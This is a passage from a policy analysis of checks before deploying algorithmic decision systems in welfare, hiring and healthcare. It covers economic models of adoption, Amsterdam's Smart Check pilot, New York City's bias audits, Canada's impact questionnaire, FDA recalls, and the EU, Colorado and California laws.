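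Wang and colleagues concluded that such uses should be considered illegitimate unless the developer can explain how they avoid these flaws. In an early draft, they called predictive optimization presumptively illegitimate. In the abstract published in 2024, they say that it fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers promise. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) took a more case-by-case approach, drawing up questions for developers to consider about whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

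The Colorado child-protection trial showed that predictive scores can help people. However, social workers made the decisions, and nobody could have shown the benefit without a trial. The result is consistent with requiring a justification for such scores, but not with claiming that no justification is possible.

### Delay

Checks delay a system's benefits as well as its harms. In the earlier example, the checks bring a gain of $7.5 million and cost $2 million, which leaves $5.5 million. If the system would bring $1 million of benefits a month, the checks are worth their cost only if they take less than five and a half months. The loss could also go beyond money, because if the Colorado score does protect children, every month without it leaves some of them at greater risk.

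Some checks cause less delay than others. During a shadow run, the old process still makes the decisions, so people lose only the improvement the new system would have brought, if any. A pilot delivers some of the benefits while testing continues. But an approval agency with too few staff could hold up good systems for months after testing ends, and developers would have little power to hurry it.

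Critics also argue that regulation discourages innovation. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. That study concerns the fear of lawsuits, so the objection also applies to relying on lawsuits instead of prior checks. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that safety standards set in advance can encourage useful activity if companies that meet them face smaller or no penalties in court. A complete exemption would be risky for automated decisions because it would remove companies' incentive to fix faults that the checks had missed.

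### Harms that appear only in use

Tests before launch can miss some faults, such as very rare ones and confusingly worded letters. Economists disagree about what this means for the speed of adoption, and two economy-wide models of AI reach nearly opposite conclusions, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn of harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. A planner should let a sector switch when

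*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*.

- *G* is the extra output from switching now.
- *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming.
- *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming.
- *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back.
- *L* is what a sector that was stuck would lose from then on.

Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, the probability that society assigns to the technology being disastrous. Suppose *μ* starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, would take five years to arrive on average. If none has happened, *μ* falls to about 8% after five years and about 3% after ten. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt the technology first, and the others later, as confidence grows. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is eventually a reason to adopt more slowly.

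Companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too fast. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, because the sectors where it is most dangerous to society may be safe for the companies in them. Acemoglu and Lensman showed that sector-specific taxes could correct this. If such taxes aren't feasible, the government can still improve matters by banning the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk is low enough.

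Gans changed one main assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In Gans's two-period model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely, so they learn nothing by waiting. If use is reversible, it can be best to adopt the technology fully at once, even when it is likely to do more harm than good in the first period.

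Suppose a system brings $1 million of benefits a year, and there is a 30% chance that it has a fault that does $4 million of harm a year. Benefits in the second year count for 90% as much as those in the first. If a year of full use reveals any fault and the deployer can then stop, the expected value in millions is

1 − (0.3 × 4) + (0.9 × 0.7 × 1) = 0.43.

The average loss in the first year is $0.2 million, but the deployer learns whether to continue. The table compares this with a year-long test that hurts nobody, provides the same information and, for simplicity, costs nothing.

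| How a fault comes to light | Deployer can stop later | Deployer can't stop later |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Start at once: +0.43 | Never start: 0 |
| In a harmless one-year test | Test first: +0.63 | Test first: +0.63 |

The answer also depends on how likely the fault is. If the chance is 10% and the deployer can stop later, starting at once is worth $1.41 million and testing first is worth $0.81 million. When use reveals as much as testing, testing first is better only if the first year of untested use would do more harm than good on average, which in this example means the chance of a fault is above 25%.

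Benefit and hiring systems fit neither model exactly. A shadow run can uncover a bad score without harming anyone, as Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption suggests. But it can't show that people will misunderstand a letter, so Gans is right that some learning requires real use. A deployer can usually switch software off but can't undo everything it has done to people. Gans considers a technology reversible if its future use can stop, which understates the harm of learning from a wrongly stopped benefit.

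Gans also models learning as proportional to use, but in practice small trials can reveal a great deal. If a fault affects one person in 100, a 300-person pilot has a 95% chance of including someone affected. Starting small catches most common faults without exposing everyone to them. Finding rare faults requires wider use, with someone watching for them and a way to stop. In a related paper, Gans found that the best form of regulation depends heavily on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits, and called for flexible rules.

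### Large companies and existing law

Requiring approval may favor large companies because much of the cost is fixed. A $2 million audit would cost a vendor with $10 million in yearly revenue 20% of that revenue, but would cost a vendor with $1 billion only 0.2%. Large companies can also afford to influence how regulators write the standards. If approval leaves fewer vendors, more employers could end up using the same model, which might worsen the problem of one tool rejecting the same people everywhere.

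Governments could reduce the burden on small vendors by requiring full audits only for high-risk uses, paying for shared test data, or letting several customers rely on one audit of the parts of a tool that are the same for all of them. They can't remove the burden entirely, because a small vendor's tool can hurt as many people as a large one's. Without any requirement, though, a careful small company has to compete with rivals that save money by not testing.

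Others say existing law is enough. Laws on discrimination, consumer protection and fair procedure generally apply whether a person or a program makes the decision, and courts have used them to stop several harmful systems. SafeRent's settlement even required that future scores be validated. A new agency might duplicate this work, or apply one definition of "algorithm" to products with little in common.

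But existing law works best for people who know that software affected them, can get evidence about it and can wait years for a ruling. Its protection can also shrink, as it did when US federal regulators abandoned disparate-impact claims in lending. Johnson and colleagues found that explicit bans on particular uses took far less time and money than asking courts to apply older laws. Lawsuits may be enough where victims can easily identify the harm and recover their losses. The case for prior checks is strongest for systems that make decisions about many people who would struggle to discover a mistake, such as welfare claimants and job applicants.

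## What happened where checks were tried

A check before use is worthwhile only if it finds faults and someone acts on them. Amsterdam, New York City, the Canadian government and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have each tried a different kind, and many American local governments ask vendors to describe their own products on a standard form. Nobody set up these checks as experiments, so it is often hard to tell what would have happened without them. But records show what each one found or missed, and sometimes what officials did next.

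### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to the city's investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint story by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to replace the caseworker's screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and save €2.4 million a year.

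The developers tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems. They used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postal codes, and picked a type of model that shows how each input affects the score. But they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, which could reflect the prejudices of the people who chose the cases.

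The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated several for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

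The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group, so that each group would bear the same burden of pointless investigations. The first version's rate of wrongful flags was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants. But a smaller share of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, so a city that looked only at how reliable the flags were would have concluded that the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between measures of fairness.

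### From a harmless test to a live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was close to a shadow run. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few deployers do. The caseworkers were biased the other way, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

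The developers then reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found errors in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones. The developers could count each Western case with errors as 1.25 cases and each non-Western case with errors as 0.83, then reverse these weights for cases without errors. Both groups would have a weighted error rate of 50%, so the model would no longer learn that one group makes more errors.

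Reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities on the city's chosen measure. It did not help men, and it widened a gap that disadvantaged full-time parents. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's public entry on the project, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists a privacy assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. According to the entry, the model judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

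Both claims failed in a live pilot in mid-2023, when the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications and its flags could lead to investigations. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed a closer look. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants.

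The system flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the rate for women would have been about 22% higher. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. A longer pilot could have settled the matter, but it would also have led to more needless investigations.

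The design of the pilot also made the results harder to interpret. According to the joint news story, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports wrote in its account of its methods that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the model did replace it, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier performance on other applicants. Leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have allowed a fair comparison.

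### Why Amsterdam stopped, and what that means

The model's most persistent critics were the people it would have assessed. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in the fall of 2021. It persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it called on the city to end the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead. Elected councilors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

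In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Supporters of such projects can argue that the safeguards worked. The city measured the results, published its model and abandoned it after 1,600 applications, whereas the officials behind Robodebt pressed on after a discouraging pilot. But stopping the model did nothing about the bias the city had found in its caseworkers, who went back to screening every application. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that going back was also a decision with consequences. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed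 it several times.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thinks the idea was unsound from the start. He warned that correcting for nationality could leave the model with hard-to-detect biases against narrower groups, such as migrant women. The problems with parents and with the reversed bias give this warning some support. He also questioned whether a city may use data on past behavior to judge what people will do. A pilot could not settle this question, because his objection would apply even to a model that performed well.

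In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Smart Check partly supports this. The test that harmed no one exposed the bias against migrants, but nobody saw the reversed bias until the model was screening real applicants. All the written assessments and consultations came before that, and most ended in approval.

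### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried a much simpler check on private employers. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

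The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, using the same comparison of selection rates as the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.8. But most real audits lack the race or sex of some applicants. The table adds 50 applicants of unknown sex to the example and shows what happens if all are women.

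| | Women selected | Women who applied | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known applicants only | 40 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Tool rejected all 50 unknown applicants | 40 | 150 | 0.53 |
| Tool selected all 50 unknown applicants | 90 | 150 | 1.20 |

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Among audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

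For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top ten and nine of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.11, but the audit would not reveal it. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed with invented and real recruitment data that the median measure can underestimate bias. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits.

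An audit may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. Auditors can pool data from several employers, so the data may include few or none of that employer's own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use "test data", and some generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores would tend to pass any test of bias, even if the real tool is biased. The law also covers only the tool, as Galdón-Clavell notes, and not the rest of the hiring process.

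### Employers that posted nothing

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same résumé screener, and only one would need an audit because it gave the score more weight than any other factor. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool,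 considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish their ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a company with a ratio of 0.5 can keep using its tool, but publishing that figure might help an applicant sue for discrimination under other laws. The fines for not publishing are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

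The published results are therefore probably better than average. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, whereas Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. For example, if every audit had 20 ratios and exactly one was below 0.8, 95% of all ratios would still be above 0.8.

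Enforcement depended on complaints from applicants, who seldom know how an employer weighs a score. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

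Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some employers avoided automated hiring tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. It is unknown whether applicants benefited, since the recruiters who replaced the tools may also be biased and don't have to be audited.

Enforcement may now become stricter. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but employers could still use a tool with poor audit results unless another law stopped them.

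### Canada's impact questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. Officials answer an online questionnaire about the system, its data, the people it affects, and whether they could reverse a wrong decision. Answers about risk add points, and the percentage of the maximum score determines an impact level from I to IV. Departments have more duties under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making at higher levels.

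| Level | Share of maximum score | Outside experts who must review it | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a Cabinet committee |

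Other questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If these answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the risk score falls by 15%. For example, enough precautions would lower a benefits system's score from 55% to about 47%, moving it from level III to level II, and the department would no longer have to leave the final decision to a person. This rewards precautions, but it also gives officials who want to fully automate a decision a reason to describe their precautions generously.

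The questionnaire makes officials think about appeals and data quality early, and it scales duties to the risk, in line with the economic argument for sorting systems. But it involves no testing. Officials who filled it in honestly for the American hospital score could have reported that the score left out race and predicted costs well, without discovering that it passed over sicker Black patients. The outside review at level II and above is more likely to catch such a fault, depending on what data the reviewers see.

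Few systems went through the process in its early years. In April 2024 the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden published a database of about 300 federal AI tools and projects, when the government's public portal held only 18 assessments. Not every missing assessment was a violation, because many of the tools did not make or support decisions about people, and the directive exempted systems that departments had bought or built before April 2020. As in New York, outsiders could not easily tell an exempt system from one whose owner had ignored the rules. In November 2025 the government launched a register of more than 400 AI systems, which makes it easier to ask why a particular system has no assessment.

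Readers can't tell from the published assessments whether the questionnaire led anyone to change or abandon a project. A department might drop a risky idea halfway through the form and never publish the assessment, so the questionnaire could have prevented harm without any public record of it. To find out, researchers would need the draft assessments and details of the projects that departments rejected.

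### Recalls of AI medical devices

Unlike New York's auditors, the FDA can keep a product off the market, because companies can't legally sell certain medical devices without its authorization. (The Epic sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without going through this process.) But most AI devices go through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new study on patients.

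In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The researchers linked recalls to a lack of publicly reported clinical validation, which means testing a device's performance on patients or their data.

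The link makes sense, since a test on patients could reveal a measurement error before launch. The early timing of many recalls also suggests that some of the faults were detectable by then. But the devices also differed in other ways. Publicly traded companies made about half of them and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. These companies may have rushed products to market to please investors, as the researchers suggested, or their devices may have been more widely used.

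Wider use alone can produce more recalls. If a fault affects one patient in 5,000, hospitals that use a device on 100,000 patients will see it about 20 times, while those that use an equally faulty device on 1,000 patients will most likely never see it. The maker of the first device will probably issue a recall and the maker of the second will not.

A recall may also concern a defect that no clinical study would have found, such as a fault introduced by a later software update, and some companies may have done studies they did not report. A more convincing comparison would match devices by type, age and number of patients. Better still, regulators could require validation for some types of device before others and see whether recalls fell.

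### Vendors that describe their own products

Public agencies buy most of their AI from private vendors and often know little about how it works. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organizations, therefore wrote a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics like training data, testing and intended use. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organizations have used it.

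For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues reviewed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Agencies wanted the forms to help them judge risks, while vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked the details about design and testing that an agency would need to decide whether to buy. The coalition mostly checked whether a form was complete and left each government to judge the quality of the answers.

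Vendors have understandable reasons to say little on the forms. The coalition keeps a public registry of them, so a frank answer about error rates could help a competitor or a plaintiff, and a vendor that admits a weakness might lose a sale to one that never looked for any. Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting conversations, and recommend combining them with outside evaluation. Their study is small and its participants were already interested in the coalition, so it is better evidence of how such forms fail than of how often they do.

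Governments rely on similar reports from their own staff. New York City depends on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use, a practice that came up in a 2026 state audit (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but the list could still be incomplete.

### When a check changes a decision

Of these five checks, only Amsterdam's is known to have stopped a particular system. The table shows what evidence each check used and what power it had.

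| Check | Main evidence | Who could block the system |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check pilot | Real applications | City official in charge |
| New York bias audit | Real applicants, often pooled; sometimes invented data | Nobody, on the basis of the result |
| Canadian assessment | Officials' own answers | Department head or Treasury Board, at levels III and IV |
| FDA authorization | Often similarity to an existing device | FDA |
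| Vendor FactSheet | Vendor's own answers | Agency considering the purchase |

Testing on real data was the most useful way to find faults. Amsterdam's pilot revealed problems that its written assessments and consultants had missed, and Epic's sepsis model looked much worse once Michigan researchers tried it on their own hospital's patients. Australia launched its aged-care tool without testing the final rules on real data, so it had no comparable result to act on.

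Independent reviewers helped when the people running a check had little wish to find problems. New York's employers choose and pay their auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. When the Comptroller's staff, who worked for neither the employers nor the city, reviewed the same documents as the city, they found many more possible violations. In Amsterdam, journalists found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not examined.

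But Amsterdam ended Smart Check on its own, without an independent regulator. The Dutch childcare scandal had recently brought down a government, the model was public, and Groot Wassink expected critics to hold him responsible. A private employer that keeps its screening tool secret faces much less of this pressure. A bad result is likely to change its decision only if the law sets a limit and an agency checks whether companies obey it.

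Five cases can't prove that these features cause better decisions, and the best-documented checks may not be typical. The cases do give some idea of what checks cost. Amsterdam spent about €535,000 on its project, including building the model, while Robodebt's net loss to the Australian government was roughly 600 times as much. If one in every 600 projects like Amsterdam's prevented a failure on that scale, the savings would roughly cover the cost of all 600, even without counting the harm to claimants.

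## Laws that require checks before use

Amsterdam ended Smart Check because the official in charge chose to. A law can make the outcome depend less on who is in charge, by requiring a test, setting a limit or giving a regulator the power to refuse. The European Union, Colorado, California and the US federal government have all written rules for automated decisions, but those rules differ widely in what they require before a deployer starts using a system. The EU has postponed its main preventive duties, and Colorado repealed its own before they took effect.

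### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page argues that the law is needed because people often can't find out why a system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or public benefits hard to recognize. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. Those listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance.

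The European Commission's *Essential Services* page explains which systems count as high-risk. A system that flags benefit applications for a fraud check is high-risk even if a caseworker then takes over, so fraud models like those in Sweden and Amsterdam would be covered. The insurance category covers only risk assessment and pricing, not software that a health insurer uses to judge claims. A private European insurer could therefore probably use a tool like nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for care without meeting the high-risk duties. These limits may still change, because the Commission was consulting on guidelines for the high-risk list until June 23, 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). Robodebt's arithmetic would fall outside the Act altogether because people wrote all of its rules.

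Software in a listed field can also be exempt from the checks if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's examples are scheduling interviews and checking an applicant's bar membership against an official register. The developer decides whether the exception applies, but it must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. Outsiders should therefore be able to see which developers have claimed the exception, whereas in New York they can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the audit law.

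Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on the purpose the developer states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising, according to the law firm William Fry. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because a manager could paste résumés into it. An employer that turns one into a screening tool generally takes on the developer's duties, which few employers could meet.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must assess its risks, test it, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The developer must then put the system through a conformity assessment, declare that it complies, attach the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and register it, as activeMind.legal sets out.

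For hiring, credit and benefit systems, the developer carries out that assessment itself, with no outside body involved, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies its quality management, compares its documents with the legal requirements, and checks its design process. The Commission can require outside assessment for these systems after considering how well self-assessment has worked.

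Self-certification under the Act has more force than the American vendor FactSheets, because regulators can demand the documents and impose fines. But it doesn't require an independent review before a system is first used. European developers will have much the same reasons as those vendors to judge their own systems favorably, though they risk more by making a false declaration.

Most of a deployer's duties apply while the system is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to a trained person with the authority to act, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights. The deployer must also tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a system at work, and a public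 authority may not use a system that the developer has failed to register.

Some deployers must also complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. An ordinary private employer does not have to complete the assessment.

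In this assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. The deployer sends the result to a regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval. It also doesn't have to run the system on its own past cases, and it may rely on the developer's existing assessment for a similar use. The assessment could therefore miss a fault that would show up only in data, as Canada's questionnaire could.

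According to the Austrian regulator RTR, a person who receives an adverse decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned.

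The regulation says lawmakers postponed the date because the technical standards that tell developers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. Keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than lawmakers thought justified. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said it would prevent legal uncertainty.

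Missing standards are a good reason to delay a certificate of compliance with them, but a weaker reason to delay the deployer's duties. A welfare agency doesn't need a European technical standard to write down whom its fraud model might hurt, or to tell claimants that it uses the model, but the regulation postponed those duties too.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterward, and the European Union made clear that this exemption covers every later copy of the same model. A vendor that sells a résumé screener to one employer on December 1, 2027 can sell the same product to a thousand more employers in 2028 and 2029 without certifying it. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid improvements that might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must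 comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they have changed.

One amendment makes it easier to test for bias. A bias audit may need data on ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law restricts. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The new regulation extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, under strict conditions, but doesn't require anyone to check for bias.

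Critics attacked the postponement for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", so companies will face nearly the same burden later. European digital-rights groups had opposed the wider package since the Commission proposed it in November 2025, calling it a rollback of fundamental rights. The text supports Raposo on the main duties, which are largely intact. But because of the delay, anyone who applies for a job or a benefit in 2027 will have to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

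### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and the legislature later delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Businesses objected to its broad duties to manage risk and write impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. The AI developer xAI challenged the law in federal court, and a Trump administration executive order against state AI laws put further pressure on it.

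On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the Colorado AI Act, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. Governor Polis signed a replacement on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), xAI's case was still pending and could delay the new law as well. Because the court's order was temporary, it did not settle whether a state may require checks before use.

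The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the 2024 Act and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers work, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. The table compares the duties in the two laws.

| | 2024 Act | Senate Bill 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty; older discrimination laws apply |
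| Risk-management program | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year | None |
| Discrimination that a company discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, data, limits, and how they tested for discrimination | Uses, data, known limits and instructions |
| Notice that a system is in use | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
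| After an adverse decision | The main reasons | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role in it |
| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

The 2024 Act required companies to look for discrimination even if nobody had complained. Under the new law, a lender can use a credit model for years without comparing its results for different groups. The lender will have to tell rejected applicants about the model and, on request, name its developer and the kinds of data the model used. But applicants still won't see how the model treated anyone else, so the notices will do little to reveal a gap like the one in the American hospital score.

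The notices could still lead to more lawsuits because they tell people that software was involved. The law creates no new right to sue, but people can still sue under older discrimination laws, and courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. The law also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of such a system (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor in Workday's position could not use its contracts to pass that liability to the employers who buy its software.

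Under the law's definition of human review, the reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, consider the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. This is stronger protection than Australia's aged-care assessors can offer. However, a company can refuse a review that isn't "commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define.

The law exempts hospitals and health insurers covered by federal privacy law from most of its duties, except in hiring. It also excludes activities related to fraud prevention from its definition of consequential decisions, so an agency might argue that the law doesn't cover a system like Michigan's MiDAS.

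Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. He must also adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. Those rules could strengthen the law, for example by specifying what a useful explanation contains, but they can't easily restore an impact assessment requirement that the legislature has just removed.

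### California's rules and the human exception

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They apply to larger for-profit businesses but not to public agencies. From January 1, 2027, a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision about work, housing, education, lending or healthcare must notify the people affected before using it. The notice explains how the technology works and what rights they have. People can ask for an explanation of the result and can often opt out.

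A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Employers have another exception for hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception has a good reason to test its tool, since it might later have to defend its claim that the tool meets both conditions.

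California also requires a written risk assessment, which Colorado no longer does. A business must complete the assessment before a new use begins, or by the end of 2027 if the use began before 2026. The assessment describes the purpose, the data and the possible harms, including discrimination, and weighs the risks against the benefits. The business must send the agency a summary and a senior manager's attestation, and provide the full document on request. No official has to approve the assessment before the business goes ahead.

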